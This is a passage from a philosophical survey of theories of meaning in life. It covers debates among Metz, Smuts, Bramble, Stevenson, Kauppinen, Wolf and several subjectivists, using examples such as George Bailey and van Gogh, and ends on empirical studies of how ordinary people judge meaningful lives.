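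Landau also imagines a second Einstein who works just as hard as the real one but is beaten by a rival who publishes the theory of relativity two days earlier. He doubts that this man's life would be highly meaningful, and concludes that results matter more than Metz admits. Metz agrees that success adds a great deal of meaning, but denies that this makes him a consequentialist, since the person must at least foresee the results, work hard for them and avoid degrading means.

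Kukita criticizes the theory's account of art. Metz holds that great art deals with fundamental matters such as love, war and death. Kukita points to Basho's most famous haiku, about the sound of a frog jumping into an old pond, and to another about fleas, lice and a horse urinating near the poet's pillow. Kukita argues that if these poems count as being about something fundamental, the notion is arbitrary and ambiguous, and if they don't, great art need not deal with fundamental matters.

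Metz prefers to say that the poems do have fundamental subjects. He reads the horse poem as conveying poverty, irritation and loneliness, and thinks the frog poem may prompt reflection on change, or on being absorbed by nature. If that reply fails, he would say instead that fundamental subjects are characteristic of great art but not necessary for it.

Neither reply is fully convincing. A sympathetic reader can find loneliness or change in almost any poem, good or bad, so the theory would do little to distinguish great art from the rest. The fallback reply is more plausible, but it allows exceptions, whereas Metz set out to find what all these achievements have in common.

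### Is meaning a separate value?

Kershnar (2014), in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, argues that Metz fails to show that meaning in life exists. What Metz calls meaning may just be objective well-being, which consists of things other than pleasure and satisfied desires that make a person's life go better, such as knowledge and virtue.

Metz (2014), in *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value*, replies that people can gain meaning by giving up well-being of every kind. A professor might volunteer to run the department and sit through dull meetings so that colleagues can do more rewarding things. A woman in a lifeboat without enough seats might give up her seat and drown. The lifeboat is the stronger case, because Kershnar could say that the professor exchanges one kind of well-being for another, whereas the woman who drowns has no future well-being.

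A skeptic could still describe her sacrifice as morally admirable and deny that it has a further value called meaning. Picasso's paintings are not moral achievements, but the skeptic could explain their value to his life as objective well-being. Van Gogh's posthumous success seems to fit neither description, since it came too late to benefit him and did not make him a better person. Metz thinks it added meaning to his life, but Kershnar doubts that anyone can gain meaning after death.

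Metz also accuses Kershnar of inconsistency for doubting that meaning exists while relying on judgments about which lives have more of it. This is unfair, because Kershnar argues that even if there is meaning in life, Metz's theory probably doesn't capture it.

Kershnar describes a peasant woman in a shtetl, a small Jewish town in Eastern Europe. She does little deep reasoning and accepts what her rabbi tells her, but her life is full of love, laughter, family and tradition. Kershnar thinks her life has more meaning than that of an influential philosopher and violinist who has much less love and family. Metz is not confident that her life has more meaning, but he agrees that it has meaning and thinks he can explain why. Loving people means imagining what it is like to be them, judging that they are good and acting for their sake, and he counts all of this as using reason. Deep love is also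 directed at people's character, which explains much of the course of their lives.

Metz added in 2015 that a person can gain notable meaning by supporting what is fundamental to one other person, such as a spouse, and not only what is fundamental to humanity. This lets him explain why the nurse's care for a sick parent is meaningful, but he has to use a very broad sense of "reason".

One of his 2015 examples doesn't fit the theory even then. A drunk driver kills a young woman, and her family uses her death in a campaign that reduces drunk driving. Metz thinks some of the resulting meaning belongs to her life, although she did not use her reason to bring it about. Metz has still kept the core of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists his 2024 debate book with Joshua Seachris among accounts in which meaning comes from exercising one's rational nature in exceptional ways.

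### What an observer could check

Metz is willing to compare how meaningful lives are, though Wolf warns against ranking them. He judges that his life as a middle-aged teacher and father is much more meaningful than his life as a depressed teenager who depended on drugs and tried to skip school, and that Einstein's life was more meaningful than his own. He would compare people by how much they used their intelligence and in how many ways, how hard they tried, how fundamental and widespread the things they worked on were, how much good they did, and how their lives developed. He doubts that these factors can be weighed exactly, so it may be possible to say only that two lives are "in the same ballpark".

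Some philosophers reject any such assessment from outside. Kukita does not want anyone else to judge his life. In *Is Meaning in Life Comparable?*, Morioka (2015) argues that the central question is whether one's own life, as it is, has any meaning, and that nobody can compare this meaning with the meaning in other people's lives. Metz replies that a father can be just as anxious about whether his children's lives have meaning. He adds that a judgment may be offensive to express and still be true.

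If Metz is right about this, observers can check a good deal, though they still need the person's own account for some of it.

| Part of the theory | What an observer could check | What the person could report |
|---|---|---|
| Use of reason | Difficulty of the work, skill, time spent | Intentions, effort |
| Fundamental conditions | How much else they explain, whether the work succeeded | What she was trying to achieve |
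| Attraction | Signs in her behavior | Pride, love, boredom |
| Moral constraint | The means she used | Her motives |
| Life story | What happened, and what led to what | How she connects the events |
| Anti-meaning | Destructive acts | Hatreds and prejudices she keeps private |

The observer's column involves judgment, as the disagreement over Basho shows. People would report most of what is in the last column only if a researcher asked about it specifically. A general question about how meaningful life feels mainly measures attraction. A contented man with racist beliefs presumably thinks they are true, so he has no reason to lower his score because of them.

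The bored Mother Teresa might honestly rate the meaning in her life 2 out of 7. If she then came to love her work, she might rate it 6, even though she was helping the same people in the same way. On Metz's theory, her new attitude might add some meaning to her life, but her work would have given it meaning even while she was bored.

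## Theories on which a life can be meaningful without feeling so

Metz doesn't require people to feel anything about their work, but he holds that pride and love can add some meaning to a life. Smuts (2013), in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life*, gives such feelings no role. He argues that a person's life is meaningful to the extent that it promotes the good, by which he means that the person is causally responsible for good things. The person need not have intended these things or even know about them, and they count even if someone else would have brought them about anyway. Smuts includes moral worth, achievement and beauty among the goods, as well as help to other people, and he has no formula for weighing them against each other.

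### George Bailey's mistake

Smuts takes his main example from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946). George Bailey runs his family's bank in Bedford Falls. When the bank is about to fail, he decides his life has come to nothing and thinks of killing himself. An angel then shows him Pottersville, the grim town Bedford Falls would have become if he had never been born. George sees how much good he has done and changes his mind.

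Smuts argues that George's life was already meaningful before this tour and that George had misjudged it. That is a problem for subjectivists who equate meaning with felt fulfillment, because on their view George could not have been mistaken. To use the example against hybrid theories, Smuts supposes that the angel never comes and George dies that night without any sense of fulfillment. Smuts thinks George's life would still have been highly meaningful, although the harm done by his suicide would probably count against it. He then generalizes that, whatever attitude a theory requires, we can imagine someone who lacks it and still lives a meaningful life.

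Both arguments have gaps. *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled* defends a form of subjectivism on which people can be wrong about their own lives. On this view, the process of becoming more fulfilled makes a life meaningful for a person, and someone could presumably go through it without noticing. A subjectivist who bases meaning on reaching one's goals can also say that George was wrong about whether he had reached his.

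Wolf can reply that George despairs on one night, after years of caring about his family and neighbors. She can then treat him as she treats Tolstoy, whose life had a meaning that he temporarily couldn't see. To refute her, Smuts needs a George who never cared. Such a George might have run the bank for decades only because nobody else would, felt trapped every day, and lent people the money for their homes without any interest in whether they were happy there. Many readers would still find this life meaningful, but they would be less sure of it, and the case would resemble Wolf's alienated housewife, about whom philosophers already disagree. The George of the film is a persuasive example partly because he loves the people he helps.

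Smuts also argues from the way people talk. Someone who worries about meaning might say, "My life is insignificant." Such people are dissatisfied *because* they think their lives lack a certain kind of value, and they are concerned with whether that is true. Smuts doesn't regard this argument as decisive, but it fits George well. If George had only been missing a feeling, a drug could have helped him as much as the tour did. Smuts agrees with Wolf that people want to be fulfilled and want their fulfillment to be appropriate. But he thinks meaning is part of what makes fulfillment appropriate, so he sees no reason to make fulfillment part of meaning.

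### The replaceable benefactor

Bramble (2015), in *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life*, also does not require any feeling. On his view, a life as a whole was meaningful just in case the world is better in some way because the person existed. A life is meaningful at a particular time just in case it would be good in some way if the person survived at that time. George's life is therefore meaningful even at his lowest point, since his family would be better off if he lived. Unused opportunities don't add meaning, so a millionaire who could give a fortune to Oxfam but never will gets no meaning from being able to.

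Bramble and Smuts disagree about people whose good deeds somebody else would have done. Suppose Ana saves a drowning man, but if she had never been born, Tom would have saved him just as quickly. On Smuts's account, the rescue makes Ana's life more meaningful because she caused something good. Bramble instead compares the world with Ana to the world without her. The man survives in both, so the rescue adds no meaning to her life. If everything Ana did was like this, her life had no meaning on Bramble's view, however many people she saved.

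Now suppose that Tom, because he doesn't have to swim, spends the time bandaging a child's foot, which is worth 5. Ana's existence now makes a difference of 5. It seems odd that the bandage should add meaning to her life when the rescue does not. But the example suggests that perfect replacement is rare. The people who could step in usually have something else to do, so people often make some difference by doing work that others (or an AI system) could do equally well.

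Metz (2017) sides with Smuts in *Neutrality, Partiality, and Meaning in Life*. He thinks a rescuer like Ana could reasonably be proud, even if someone else would have done the same. Scientists are proud of discovering something first, although they usually expect that others would have discovered it in time. Parents want to raise their children with love themselves, even if a stepfather would have done it just as well. And a contract killer can't excuse a murder by pointing out that the client would have hired someone else. Bramble considers an easier rescue, in which the rescuer only has to wade into shallow water, but Metz suspects that this ease distorts people's judgment.

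Smuts's own argument uses a more extreme case, in which Hitler once gave a hot meal to a hungry child and, had he never existed, another Nazi would have carried out the same genocide just as effectively. The only difference Hitler made would then be the meal. If a life's meaning depends on the difference it makes, his life was meaningful, which Smuts finds absurd. Smuts is arguing against the philosopher Erik Wielenberg's notion of "external meaning", but the example is also a problem for Bramble's view, which requires only that the world be better *in some way*. Bramble could answer that one meal makes a life barely meaningful, but few people would call Hitler's life even barely meaningful.

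The difference one makes still seems to matter to people. Smuts imagines a reversed version of the film in which the town is happier without George. His mother has another son, who gets rich and invests in Bedford Falls, and his wife marries a more cheerful man. George would surely be devastated to see this. Smuts explains that George would be upset because he loves these people and because the tour would hide the good he really did. This is plausible, but it also means the original Pottersville only made George's contribution easier to see. Perhaps causing good and making a difference are relevant to different questions. Ana can be proud of the rescue, but when deciding where to work as a lifeguard, she has reason to choose a beach without Tom.

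### Whose good, and which good

Smuts leaves the list of goods open, whereas Chad Stevenson restricts it to one. In *Consequentialism, Welfarism, and Meaning in Life* (2024), Stevenson argues that a life gains meaning only insofar as it promotes or protects the well-being of others. Stevenson's doctoral thesis, *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, adds that harming others subtracts from meaning, so a life's meaning depends on the net balance.

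Stevenson's theory doesn't count a person's own well-being toward the meaning of their life, which avoids a problem for simpler theories. Metz describes a hungry mother who can either eat some food or give it to her hungry son, when the food would do her slightly more good. He thinks eating it would add no meaning to her life, and Stevenson's theory implies the same. Smuts's account, as he states it, doesn't exclude a person's own well-being, though he agrees that a happy life of trivial amusements isn't very meaningful.

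But if only well-being counts, art and science add meaning only by benefiting someone. Kauppinen (2015), in *Meaningfulness*, objects that artistic and scientific achievements seem to add meaning whether or not they make anyone better off. Stevenson could reply that famous achievements have usually benefited many people, but that wouldn't explain how proving a deep theorem that nobody ever read could add meaning to a mathematician's life.

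Stevenson also tries to explain why so many philosophers want to include feeling. They share what Stevenson calls the "anti-alienation intuition", that a life can hardly be meaningful if the person living it is alienated from it. Stevenson thinks this intuition is really about fulfillment, which is a separate way for a life to be good. On this view, as on Smuts's, the George who felt trapped for decades had a very meaningful but very unfulfilling life.

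This is a clear description of his life, but Wolf could just as clearly say that it was very useful but lacked meaning. The philosopher G. E. Moore, whom Metz quotes, concluded that people who ask about the meaning of life often want to know "the use of a man's life". If usefulness and meaning are different, Smuts and Stevenson may have given a theory of usefulness rather than meaning. Both sides can agree that George did much good and never enjoyed it, so they disagree about what people want when they want their lives to have meaning.

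### Feelings that would be fitting

In *Meaningfulness and Time*, Kauppinen argues that a life is meaningful when certain feelings toward it would be appropriate, such as pride and hope from the person living it and admiration from others. A life can be meaningful even if nobody has these feelings.

A feeling may or may not fit its object. The relevant kind of pride involves the thought that one is responsible for something excellent, so it doesn't fit a seven-foot tower of beer cans, even if many people "like" the tower on social media. A feeling can also be fitting when a person doesn't have it. Kauppinen points out that it is fitting for a dehydrated person to want water, even if he doesn't. Felt meaning, like a belief, can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. George was unable to feel the pride that would have fit his life, and the despair he felt did not fit it.

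On what Kauppinen calls the Teleological View, these feelings fit a life in which "challenging efforts lead to lasting successes". A project adds more meaning the more valuable its goal is, the more fully the person adopts the goal and uses her abilities to pursue it, the harder she is to replace, and the more she succeeds and changes for the better. His example is Martin Luther King's leadership of the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56. King and others organized a car pool for people who couldn't walk to work, and kept it running despite police harassment, arrests and bombings. Kauppinen thinks that if a strongly worded letter had been enough to end segregation, sending it would have added less meaning to the campaigners' lives. Meaning also depends on how the parts of a life fit together. If King had gone on to lead one bus boycott after another in different cities, his life would have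 been less inspiring, because his later work would not have built on his earlier work.

None of this requires King to have enjoyed himself. Kauppinen imagines a Gandhi who was bored by the struggle for Indian independence, like Metz's bored Mother Teresa. As long as Gandhi aimed at independence and used his abilities fully to achieve it, the struggle gave his life meaning. Kauppinen agrees with Wolf that the lives of the alienated housewife and the reluctant soldier may be less meaningful than they could be, but he attributes this to half-hearted effort rather than a lack of fulfillment. Unlike Smuts, then, he does require a state of mind, which is commitment to the goal. Bored people often make only a half-hearted effort, so boredom could be a sign that a life is less meaningful even if it isn't the reason.

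### Accidents and coercion

Commitment matters most when people do good by accident. Smuts accepts that if Sisyphus unknowingly scares vultures away from a village, his life is at least somewhat meaningful. He doubts that knowing this would make the work fulfilling for Sisyphus, because it is too simple and repetitive, just as knowing that housework is useful doesn't make it satisfying. He also distinguishes a meaningful life from one worth living, and suspects that Sisyphus would refuse his life if he could see it in advance. Kauppinen asks whether anyone would admire or be inspired by this Sisyphus, and clearly expects the answer to be no. The villagers would have reason to be glad of him, which is different from admiring him.

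A harder case for Smuts is a malicious man who is so incompetent that his attempts to hurt people keep helping them. Smuts replies that the man's malice has negative moral worth, which will often outweigh the good he causes. But if the man accidentally helped save millions of people, Smuts would say that he had lived a meaningful life. Stevenson (2024), in *Lucky Idiots and Incompetent Villains*, similarly argues that such lives can be meaningful even when the good results are mainly due to luck.

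Smuts supports this answer by reversing the example. He imagines a kind woman who devotes her life to treating the sick with leeches and does them terrible harm. If her good intentions can't make her life meaningful, he sees no reason why the villain's bad intentions should make his meaningless. But this doesn't follow if meaning requires both a good aim and a good result, as Kauppinen's view suggests, because the healer then lacks the good result and the villain lacks the good aim.

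Smuts's appeal to moral worth also raises a question of method. He responds similarly to Robert Nozick's imaginary "results machine", which produces any outcome at the push of a button. Ending a war this way would add little meaning to a life, and Smuts can explain this by saying that pushing a button isn't much of an achievement. Wells (2015), in *Meaning in Consequences*, points out that Smuts's open-ended list of goods lets him answer counterexamples by finding some further value in them. A consequentialist could even agree with Metz that Mother Teresa's life would be more meaningful if she weren't alienated from her work, because the world is better when people appreciate the good they do. If Smuts accepted this, his theory would include feeling among the goods that make a life meaningful. Wells concludes that examples alone can't settle the dispute, and that philosophers should also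 ask which theory best explains why some lives are meaningful.

Smuts and Kauppinen disagree more about coerced work than about boring work. Suppose a government forces a chemist to spend twenty years making a vaccine that saves millions of people, and she resents every day of it. On Smuts's and Stevenson's theories, this gives her life a great deal of meaning. Kauppinen thinks a project adds less meaning if other people impose the goal and the person never makes it her own. A volunteer who hated the work could still meet his condition if she was committed to its purpose.

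Smuts accepts a more extreme case than the chemist's. He borrows an example from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, in which researchers repeatedly puncture an ape to make a serum. The ape can't understand why it suffers, but the serum saves hundreds of people, and Smuts counts its life as meaningful. He can add that the life may be miserable and not worth living. He can likewise grant that the chemist's captors wronged her and ruined her life, and still hold that the people she saved count toward its meaning. It seems reasonable for her, after her release, either to be proud of the vaccine or to say that it had nothing to do with her and that the government stole twenty years of her life.

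### Distant effects and late success

In the film, George saves his brother from drowning when they are boys, and the brother grows up to save a ship full of soldiers. George seems to deserve some credit for the soldiers, but such chains of effects have no obvious end. Smuts is reluctant to say that his parents caused him to stub his toe by conceiving him, so he thinks his account needs a narrower notion of cause, which he doesn't try to supply. Without one, it is unclear whether a medieval farmer's life gains meaning from a distant descendant who cures a disease. Bramble's test has no such restriction. If nobody else would have found the cure, the world is better in some way because the farmer lived, so her life was meaningful on this test.

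Distant effects can also be bad. Bramble asks whether we would still call Einstein's life meaningful if his ideas ended up doing more harm than good, for example by making nuclear weapons possible. Kauppinen asks the same about King if his campaigns eventually proved to have had catastrophic consequences for African Americans. On any of these theories, we may not be able to know how meaningful a life was until long after it has ended.

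Success can also come late, as it did for Vincent van Gogh, who died in 1890 and became famous afterward. Kauppinen argues, about a similar case, that how well Dostoevsky's life was going in his years of struggle depends partly on how good his books turned out to be. This doesn't require the future to change the past. The rest of a soccer match can make a third-minute goal the winning goal, but it settles only the goal's importance and doesn't change the goal itself.

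The four theorists can all say that van Gogh's life was more meaningful than it seemed in 1890, but they would explain this differently. Suppose a fire had destroyed all his paintings the day after he died. Smuts counts beauty and achievement as goods, so he could say that painting them had already given van Gogh's life considerable meaning. Kauppinen would probably find less meaning in it, since the success didn't last. On Stevenson's theory, most of the meaning would be gone, because hardly anyone would have benefited. For Bramble, even the paintings' survival doesn't settle how much good van Gogh's existence did, because without him, museum visitors would have looked at something else.

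### George's two scores

If George had filled out a questionnaire before the angel arrived, he would have rated the meaning in his life 1 out of 7. A few hours later he would have rated it 7, only because he had learned more about what he had already done. On all four theories, his life was already meaningful and his low score was mistaken. Treating him for depression might have been a good idea, but it would have been wrong to conclude from his score that he needed a more meaningful life.

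Kauppinen notes that someone could score higher than Nelson Mandela on such a survey without having a more meaningful life, and he says that meaning itself is beyond empirical investigation. This seems too strong, because a researcher could find out how many families bought homes through George's bank, but couldn't use the same methods to find out whether it is good for families to have homes.

The other evidence the researcher should look for depends on the theory. On Smuts's theory, she would trace what George caused. On Bramble's, she would estimate what would have happened to the town without him, and on Kauppinen's, she would ask what he was trying to achieve and how hard he worked for it. George's own score would be of some use, particularly if he knew the facts. The man who copies out *War and Peace* all day also gave his life a 6, but a world in which he had never been born might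 be almost the same as this one.

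## The case against requiring objective worth

Smuts and Kauppinen require objective worth but not fulfillment. Subjectivists hold that meaning depends on the person's attitudes alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this view was dominant in the mid-twentieth century but lost ground in the last quarter, as philosophers developed new ways of arguing for objective value. Its defenders have since become more careful about which attitudes count.

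### Love and other attitudes

Harry Frankfurt holds that caring about something, or loving it, is enough for meaning. He and Wolf both think a meaningful life depends on "reasons of love", but he rejects her requirement that the object deserve the love. On his view, a woman who loves her goldfish has a source of meaning even if goldfish don't matter much.

Several observations support a view like Frankfurt's. A meaningful life seems to be an authentic one, and being true to oneself seems to involve acting on what one cares about. People often find meaning by becoming absorbed in their work or in another person. Meaning also gives a particular person a reason to get up in the morning, and a cause she doesn't care about can't do that, however worthy it is.

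Objectivists answer that a man who loses himself in keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head has not found meaning. The example persuades only people who already agree, but most people do, so subjectivists have looked for attitudes that someone is unlikely to have toward keeping a fixed number of hairs. Cheshire Calhoun requires the person to judge that he has good reason to value the activity for its own sake, which excludes a man who counts his hairs compulsively and thinks it silly. Frans Svensson's *A Subjectivist Account of Life's Meaning* (2017) defends a theory based on "categorical" desires, which are for something for its own sake, help to make the person who she is, and in her view make her life worth continuing. Wanting to see one's children grow up usually qualifies, unlike wanting another cup of coffee.

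Neither condition rules out every odd case, since a sufficiently eccentric man could build his identity around his hair, and Svensson accepts that such a life could be meaningful. David Wiggins raises a different difficulty. He argues that people deciding how to live want reasons that are good whether or not they choose to treat them as good, and often couldn't go on without believing they had some. This is awkward for Calhoun, because someone who judges that she has good reason to do something presumably thinks she could be wrong. But people's need to believe in such reasons doesn't show that any exist.

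Other philosophers appeal to a group's attitudes instead of an individual's. This handles the case of the lone hair-keeper, but Wolf asks why five thousand people can't be mistaken about value if one person can.

### Does anyone live for a goldfish?

Nomy Arpaly, one of the commentators in Wolf's book, thinks subjectivists can do without extra conditions because the absurd cases don't occur. She suggests comparing the ten things a person cares about most with the things that person does all the time. If the two are related in a good way, the person's life is meaningful, and if they have nothing to do with each other, the person is due for a midlife crisis. Wolf would add that the ten things must have some worth, but Arpaly considers this unnecessary because the normal adult who gets full satisfaction from keeping a goldfish "does not exist".

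Some people say that a pet gives their life all its meaning, and Arpaly mentions a website for people who want to marry their pets. She doesn't believe their reports of fulfillment. Some are wrong about plain facts, such as whether a goldfish knows when its owner is talking about it. Others may be too depressed to remember what fulfillment feels like, or so hurt by a failed relationship that they have talked themselves out of wanting anything difficult. Someone whose life revolves around a goldfish has no close relationships with other people, learns little and does nothing that others appreciate. Arpaly argues that we would have to revise much of what we believe about human beings to accept that such a person was fulfilled.

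She contrasts this adult with a child who has an intellectual disability and lives in an institution. He sees goldfish on television and, with help and immense effort, learns to keep one. The task stretches his abilities, other children come to see the fish, and the staff are pleased with him. It seems natural to say that the goldfish gives his life meaning. Psychological needs can explain why a goldfish does so much for the child and so little for the adult, but the worth of the goldfish can't, because it is the same whoever owns it.

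Wolf thinks caring for the fish has come to have worth, as basketball did, because the boy develops a skill and forms relationships. She also asks what Arpaly would say about an adult who really was fulfilled by a goldfish. Being unusual is not a defect, so Arpaly must either find another reason to deny that the adult's life is meaningful or accept that it is.

The best reason Wolf can find for her is that fulfillment consists in meeting human needs and using human capacities, which makes it more than a feeling. If a woman needs love and wrongly believes that her husband loves her, her need is unmet, however contented she is. Wolf takes this view seriously and traces it back at least to Aristotle. The view requires certain facts to be true of a person's life, but it doesn't require the things she cares about to have worth. *Axiological Values Grounded in Basic Motivational Dispositions* (Martela,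 2022) develops a related form of subjectivism, based on evolved dispositions to seek certain psychological and social experiences.

Wolf doubts that satisfying one's nature is enough for meaning, though it may be good for a person. Human nature could turn out to be belligerent, and someone might do something wonderful that has no connection with their nature. She adds that people want lives they can be proud of. These are fair points, but a subjectivist can raise a similar doubt about Wolf's own view, since she has no theory of what makes things worth caring about.

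### The student who loved horses

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, another commentator, argues that "vital engagement" can replace objective worth in Wolf's account. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and his students developed this idea after he interviewed more than a hundred eminent people. Vital engagement combines flow, which is enjoyable absorption in a challenge that matches one's abilities, with a sense that the activity matters. It usually grows over many years from an early interest.

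A shy student in one of Haidt's classes had begged her parents for riding lessons as a child, started to compete, and chose the University of Virginia for its riding team. She could name horses from earlier centuries, and most of her close friends were "horse friends". Haidt concludes that she had found meaning. He says that people who race lawn mowers do it for fun or to get into record books. He doubts that many of them read everything they can find on the history of lawn mowers or choose a college for the sport.

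Haidt worries that a successful theory of objective value would count the student's riding as meaningless because it does nothing for anyone else. He also sees bias in the activities Wolf thinks are likely to be worthwhile, such as supporting political causes, creating art and preserving natural beauty. Wolf had admitted that her examples reflect "bourgeois American values", and Haidt adds that these values are politically liberal. His criticism is partly unfair, because her examples also include family, friendship, running, cabinetmaking and baking. But bias is still a reasonable worry about any list that a few professors might draw up.

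Wolf answers the question "Who's to say?" with "No one in particular." She thinks philosophers have no special expertise about what is worthwhile, and that people judge better when they pool their experience and learn about other ways of life. The rider may know things about riding that skeptics don't, and she could be right even if she failed to convince them. Wolf also sees no harm in the rider asking whether riding is worthwhile, since philosophers ask the same about philosophy. If the rider decided that it was only fun, she could keep riding and find meaning in other parts of her life. Wolf suspects that riding does make the rider's life more meaningful.

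This is a good answer for people discussing how to live, but it is less reassuring if an institution has to act on a judgment of worth. A researcher who scored activities for worth, or a government that funded the best of them, would have to settle on a list of worthwhile activities, and the people who compiled it could favor people like themselves.

Replacing worth with vital engagement doesn't remove this risk. The idea of vital engagement came from interviews with eminent people, and reading about the history of one's hobby is typical of people who like books. A mechanic who has raced lawn mowers for twenty years, rebuilds the engines himself and met his closest friends at the track may be as engaged as the rider.

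Haidt also thinks people need groups larger than themselves. He cites the historian William McNeill, who felt a "strange sense of personal enlargement" while drilling in unison in the army. But Haidt ends by praising Wolf for showing why it matters to choose the right group. Opposing armies can drill equally well, so choosing rightly between them seems to require judging what each is fighting for.

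### A claim that evidence can test

Arpaly's and Haidt's arguments depend on the empirical claim that people cannot find lasting fulfillment in worthless things. If this is true, lasting fulfillment is good evidence of worth, and the copyist who honestly circles 6 year after year is at most a rare exception. Subjectivists and Wolf would then usually agree about which actual lives are meaningful, though they would still disagree about imaginary lives and about *why* a life is meaningful.

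A fair test would have to identify worthless activities without asking whether people find them fulfilling, and measure fulfillment without assuming that worthless activities can't provide it. Arpaly comes close to assuming this when she dismisses what the pet owners say. If we assume every contented goldfish owner is deluded or depressed, no evidence could count against the claim. A researcher could instead check whether the owner has friends, shows other signs of depression, or still prefers the goldfish after trying something more demanding.

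The claim is also much more plausible for some worthless things than for others. Keeping a goldfish is too simple and solitary to occupy most adults. But an activity can meet the needs Arpaly lists, such as those for intimacy, learning and appreciation, without being worthwhile. An elaborate but pointless hobby might meet them, as might an absorbing commitment to a bad cause. Evidence that people tire of dull tasks would therefore not test these harder cases.

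### Whether worth has to be objective

Even if some activities are not good enough to make a life meaningful, it may not follow that objective values exist. In *Meaning in Life and the Metaphysics of Value*, Evers (2017) separates the question of what makes a life meaningful from the question of what kind of thing value is. The hair-keeper example is relevant only to the first question. It suggests that meaningful lives are devoted to some activities rather than others, but not that the value of those activities is independent of everyone's attitudes.

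Evers compares this with ethics. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart was a utilitarian, so he judged actions by their consequences, not by whether the agent approved of them. He also thought that moral judgments express attitudes rather than state objective facts. Similarly, someone could deny that copying out *War and Peace* makes a life meaningful while admitting that she is applying her own standards. The copyist's enthusiasm would not change her verdict, because the standards are hers and not his.

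The same distinction weakens a common argument for subjectivism. Frankfurt supports his theory partly by remarking that "efforts to make sense of 'objective value' tend to turn out badly". Evers agrees that there are no objective values but denies that this supports Frankfurt's theory of meaning. People who doubt that objective moral facts exist don't usually conclude that an action is right if it satisfies the agent's desires.

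Objectivists can reply that this doesn't fully account for mistakes. Wolf observes that people sometimes realize that something they pursued enthusiastically was empty. Evers explains that they are judging their old standards by their new ones. But suppose one brother gives up gambling for teaching and comes to think gambling was a waste of time, while the other gives up teaching for gambling and comes to think the same of teaching. Both are judging their past by their present standards. Evers can say, by his own standards, that only the first brother has improved. An objectivist thinks the first brother has also discovered something, and would have done so even if Evers preferred gambling.

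Evers's most interesting argument concerns beauty. Almost everyone who believes in meaningful lives thinks that creating beauty can contribute to them, yet people disagree about what is beautiful even after long reflection. If beauty depends on people's responses and still adds meaning, objectivists must explain why other values have to be objective. They could say that beauty is subjective but giving people experiences of it is objectively good. Evers objects that promoting James Last's music might then add more meaning to a life than promoting Bach's, if it gave more people such experiences. Some objectivists might accept this, or say that the quality of the experiences matters as well as the number.

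Error theorists go further and deny that anything has objective value. J. L. Mackie argued that people who make value judgments claim to describe objective values, but that such values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe" and we have no reason to believe in them. Others argue that people believe in objective morality because the belief helped their ancestors survive, not because it is true. If the error theorists are right and meaning requires objective worth, nobody's life is meaningful, and the nurse's life has no more meaning than the copyist's.

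One reply is that we can be more certain that some lives have been meaningful than that Mackie's argument is sound. Metz similarly claims to know that some lives were meaningful but not that any non-natural entities exist, so he identifies values with natural properties. Evers is also reluctant to call Darwin's life meaningless, but he concludes that meaning doesn't require objective value. As for evolution, a belief that helped people survive may also be true, but objectivists need to explain why evolution would have led people to the truth about value.

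Wolf's requirement is modest. She thinks people can be wrong about value, but she doesn't insist that value be independent of the needs and capacities of all conscious beings. She considers defining the valuable as what a rational, perceptive and well-informed judge would value, but asks why an imaginary judge's approval should make anything valuable. Nobody has settled these questions. But Evers and Wolf can both say that the copyist's life lacks meaning however fulfilled he feels, so a researcher can doubt his score without first having a theory of value.

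### Being wrong about one's own life

Smuts and Kauppinen object that subjectivism makes it impossible for people to be mistaken about how meaningful their lives are. In *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*, W. Jared Parmer replies that being fulfilled differs from feeling fulfilled, much as being in danger differs from feeling afraid. A person is fulfilled by something when she cares about it and does what caring about it disposes her to do. Parmer bases meaning on the process of *becoming* more fulfilled. A person is in this process if she aims to do an activity well, doing it well is itself a way of benefiting what she cares about, and it requires her to care more deeply, or do more, than she has so far.

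Parmer's example is Sophie, who falls in love with philosophy as a student. She loses interest when she discovers that it involves a lot of archival research and that some opponents can reasonably resist even her best arguments. She decides to persist for a while because philosophy mattered to her for so long. According to Parmer, persisting makes her life more meaningful for her than giving up would, even if a truck kills her before her interest returns. She might well give a low score on a questionnaire during this period.

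Under this theory, people can be wrong in several ways that don't involve objective worth. George Bailey was wrong about how much he had benefited his town. Others misjudge how demanding an activity is for them, or don't notice that they have gradually stopped caring about it.

The theory also has consequences that objectivists will dislike. The drugged Sisyphus has a somewhat meaningful life, because he can discover better paths up the hill and come to care about using them. Parmer can still rank a concert pianist above a devoted player of flip cup, a drinking game, because there is far more to learn about playing the piano. But on this theory, a master pianist who has stopped developing gains no further meaning from playing, even though she might contentedly circle 7 on a questionnaire for years.

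Other subjectivists can allow for mistakes too. If meaning depends on love, as Frankfurt thinks, a man may not realize how much meaning his sister gives his life until she falls ill. Arpaly's argument requires people to be mistaken, since she thinks the devoted pet owners sincerely claim a fulfillment they don't have. Self-reports have more authority on views like the one in Michael Hauskeller's *Meaning in Life: A Subjectivist Account* (2025), which holds that meaning can be found only in how people experience living their lives. An accurate report of that experience then leaves little else to check. On Parmer's view, a researcher would also need to find out whether Sophie is still trying to do philosophy well, and on Arpaly's, whether the woman with the goldfish has any friends.

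## What people without philosophical training count as a meaningful life

Philosophers who argue about objective worth often rely on verdicts, usually their own, about imaginary lives such as the copyist's or the drugged Sisyphus's. Some psychologists and philosophers have instead asked ordinary people to judge such cases. They write vignettes, short descriptions of invented characters, and change one feature at a time. If a character loves his work in one version and is bored by it in another, the difference in average ratings shows how much his feelings affect people's judgments of his life.

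### Fulfilled by rubber bands

*The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson, 2020) reports six experiments with a total of 2,539 participants. Some of the characters described in the experiments felt interested, engaged and fulfilled, and others did not. The researchers separately varied whether the characters did anything of value for others, whether their activities made sense, and whether they were morally good.

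In the first two experiments, participants thought a life could be meaningful either because the person felt fulfilled or because the person did something valuable for others. Each factor raised ratings of meaningfulness whether or not the other was present. This fits poorly with hybrid theories, which predict that fulfillment adds a lot of meaning to a worthwhile life and none to a worthless one.

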